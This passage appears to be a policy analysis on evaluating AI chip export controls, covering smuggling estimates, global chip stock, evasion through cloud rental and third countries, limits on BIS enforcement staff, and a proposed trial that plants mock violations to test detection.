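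Epoch's estimate is a weak measure of whether a new scheme works, because an evaluator wants to know whether the chance of detection has risen, and Epoch had to assume that chance to get its total. If the number of known cases doubled after the scheme began, the model's estimate of smuggling would also double unless someone raised the assumed detection rate. The calculation based on Chinese sellers avoids this problem, so an evaluator could repeat it every year.

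Customs data are another check that doesn't depend on indictments. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so an importer there may have less reason to lie than an exporter in Malaysia. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons. For example, an importer may record where a server originally came from, while the exporter records only the next port. A sudden change in the gap after a new rule would be more informative than the size of the gap.

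### How many chips are there?

Calculating what share of the world's AI chips a scheme covers requires an estimate of the total, since nobody has counted them one by one. A correction in Epoch AI's *Changelog* implies a stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, including chips from several companies. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes dividing each quarter's revenue among the chip models on sale, then using their prices to estimate how many the company sold.

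Subtracting known holdings from estimated sales can't reveal how many chips smugglers have taken, because errors in these estimates can be larger than the number smuggled. Nvidia's revenue from computing products was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. A small change in the assumed average price, from $30,000 to $27,000 a chip, raises the estimated number sold from 3.4 million to 3.8 million. The difference of nearly 400,000 is larger than Epoch's central estimate of the chips smuggled in either 2024 or 2025. In April 2026, Epoch corrected its figures because it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The correction removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's central estimate of all smuggling to date.

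The estimates are still good enough to measure coverage roughly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. If the remaining 18% applies to a total stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, about 3.6 million are in other countries. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence runs on 100,000 GPUs, which would be about 3% of those 3.6 million if they were all H100s outside the United States and China.

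New capacity is also doubling every nine months. If a scheme keeps covering 2 million H100-equivalents while the total stock doubles, its share falls from 10% to 5%. An annual report should give the number of chips covered and their share of the stock, with the date of the stock estimate.

### Evasion that moves elsewhere

Epoch's smuggling estimate covers only chips that physically enter China. A scheme could cut that number in half while Chinese companies secretly rented the same amount of compute abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis based on Epoch's figures, estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were commercially available to rent.

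The remote-access rule of November 2026 deals with part of this but creates new boundaries. An evader could rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected operators, rent inside the United States, or import chips through a country that isn't one of the five with a special licence. The National Law Review notes that BIS can add countries to the five. An evaluator should track imports and rentals on both sides of each boundary. If suspicious shipments through Malaysia fall by 10,000 chips and those through a neighbouring country rise by 8,000, the rule has stopped at most 2,000.

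Changes in policy make before-and-after comparisons harder. Epoch found more smuggling in 2025 than in 2024, and thinks a temporary US ban on the H20 explains part of the increase. If the United States lets China buy better chips legally, demand for smuggled ones may fall regardless of the registry. One remedy is to introduce the scheme in stages to randomly chosen groups of similar data centres, and compare the groups that have it with those that don't yet. Smugglers may move from one group to the other, so the evaluator should also look at total smuggling.

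### How much can BIS check?

Somebody has to investigate the alarms. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, 54 before issuing a licence and 1,786 after shipment. They covered every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and the agency doesn't report how many concerned AI chips. Investigating the 108 alarms in the earlier example in person would equal about 6% of that year's checks.

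Export control officers at US embassies and consulates did about 88% of this work. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that there were 12 such officers in June 2025 and that BIS wanted 30. With 12 officers, each would have made about 135 checks a year, or two to three a week, often in more than one country. That leaves little time to connect 149 servers to power and get a signature from each. In February 2026, Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove put the number of officers at 11, the Lokmat Times reports.

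Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin". He said BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas, a number that may reflect new hiring or a broader definition. The administration asked Congress to raise that number to 65, the enforcement unit's positions from 299 to 669, and its budget from $122 million to $301 million. Even if Congress approved these increases, new inspectors would need training before they could tell a dummy server from a real one.

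Licensing takes staff too. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren compared that average with 38 days in 2023 and said the Commerce Department as a whole had lost roughly 20% of its staff. BIS had already noted in its annual report that the 2025 average was close to the 60 days of 2024 and well within the legal limit of 90. The licences introduced in November 2026 will add to the workload.

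An evaluator should account for how many alarms investigators can handle. If the checks produce 600 alarms a year and investigators can handle 200, an evader whose file is never opened has in practice escaped. The time to detection should run until someone opens that file.

### A trial with planted violations

An evaluator can measure how many violations a scheme misses by planting some in a trial. Real cases can't show this, because nobody knows about the violations that were missed. Nobody appears to have published such a trial of a scheme that joins identity and hardware records. Transformer describes a successful demonstration of location checks on H100s, but it didn't test them against planted violations. Convergence Analysis predicted that a worldwide chip registry would probably reduce smuggling immediately, but it based this on policy analysis, not a trial. The CSET comparison of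 inspections and signals was a simulation. The closest real experiment is probably *Global Shell Games*, in which researchers posed as customers of company-formation firms, but it tested only identity checks.

A useful trial might involve ten cloud companies, their chip suppliers and BIS for six months. The companies would agree in advance, but the staff who do the checks wouldn't know which customers or servers were part of the trial. An outside evaluator would write down the targets before the trial started and keep the list of planted cases secret.

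The evaluator would test the identity record with mock customers. Some would be real companies registered for the trial, with a fictional "restricted" parent behind two holding companies. Others would split an order of 1,200 chips among three providers or rent through a reseller. The trial also needs honest customers with unusual paperwork, because a provider could catch every mock evader by refusing anyone it didn't know.

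For the hardware record, the evaluator could borrow ideas from the IAEA's list of ways to conceal a diversion:

| Nuclear concealment method | Planted violation for chips |
|---|---|
| Replace missing items with dummies | Put replica servers with copied serial numbers among the real ones |
| Borrow material from another site | Bring in servers from a second data centre on inspection day |
| Falsify the accounts | Report working chips as scrapped, or a tenant's hours as idle |
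| Tamper with monitoring equipment | Alter the delay that a location program reports |
| Obstruct the inspectors | Keep them waiting while staff rearrange the servers |

The evaluator would store the removed servers under seal so that none actually went missing. A capacity check should reveal the hidden tenant's hours, and switching on the servers should reveal the replicas. A separate team should also be free to invent its own methods, because participants may prepare for those on a published list.

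To measure the gain from joining the records, the evaluator could give the same planted cases to three groups of reviewers: one with only the identity records, one with only the hardware records, and one with both. Some cases should have flawless identity papers, to show how often reviewers can use hardware records to catch someone who has already passed the identity check, a rate missing from the simple 80% calculation.

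A test with few planted cases gives only a rough estimate. If inspectors recognise 10 of 20 dummies, the true recognition rate could plausibly be between 27% and 73%. To find a 2% loss with 95% probability, they might then need as few as 205 checks or as many as 550. If they recognise 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40–60%. Measuring the false-alarm rate takes an even larger sample. If providers wrongly flag 2 of 100 honest mock customers, the true rate could be as low as 0.2% or as high as 7%, or between about a dozen and 350 false alarms among 5,000 customers. The evaluator could get a better figure by running the test on the providers' thousands of real customers and investigating everyone it flagged.

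The evaluator's independence matters as much as the statistics. Nvidia, the cloud companies and BIS all have reasons to want a good result, so none of them should choose the evaluator alone or be able to block publication. The published results should include misses and delays, though the evaluator could withhold the details of a successful trick until the companies had fixed the weakness.

Bribery is the hardest thing to reproduce in a trial. The evaluator could ask a senior manager to press a compliance officer to release a planted order and see whether the officer refuses, but it can't easily reproduce a partnership worth millions of dollars. A trial would therefore probably overstate how well a scheme resists insiders. Its results would also become outdated as smugglers changed their methods, so the evaluator should repeat the trial regularly with new planted cases.
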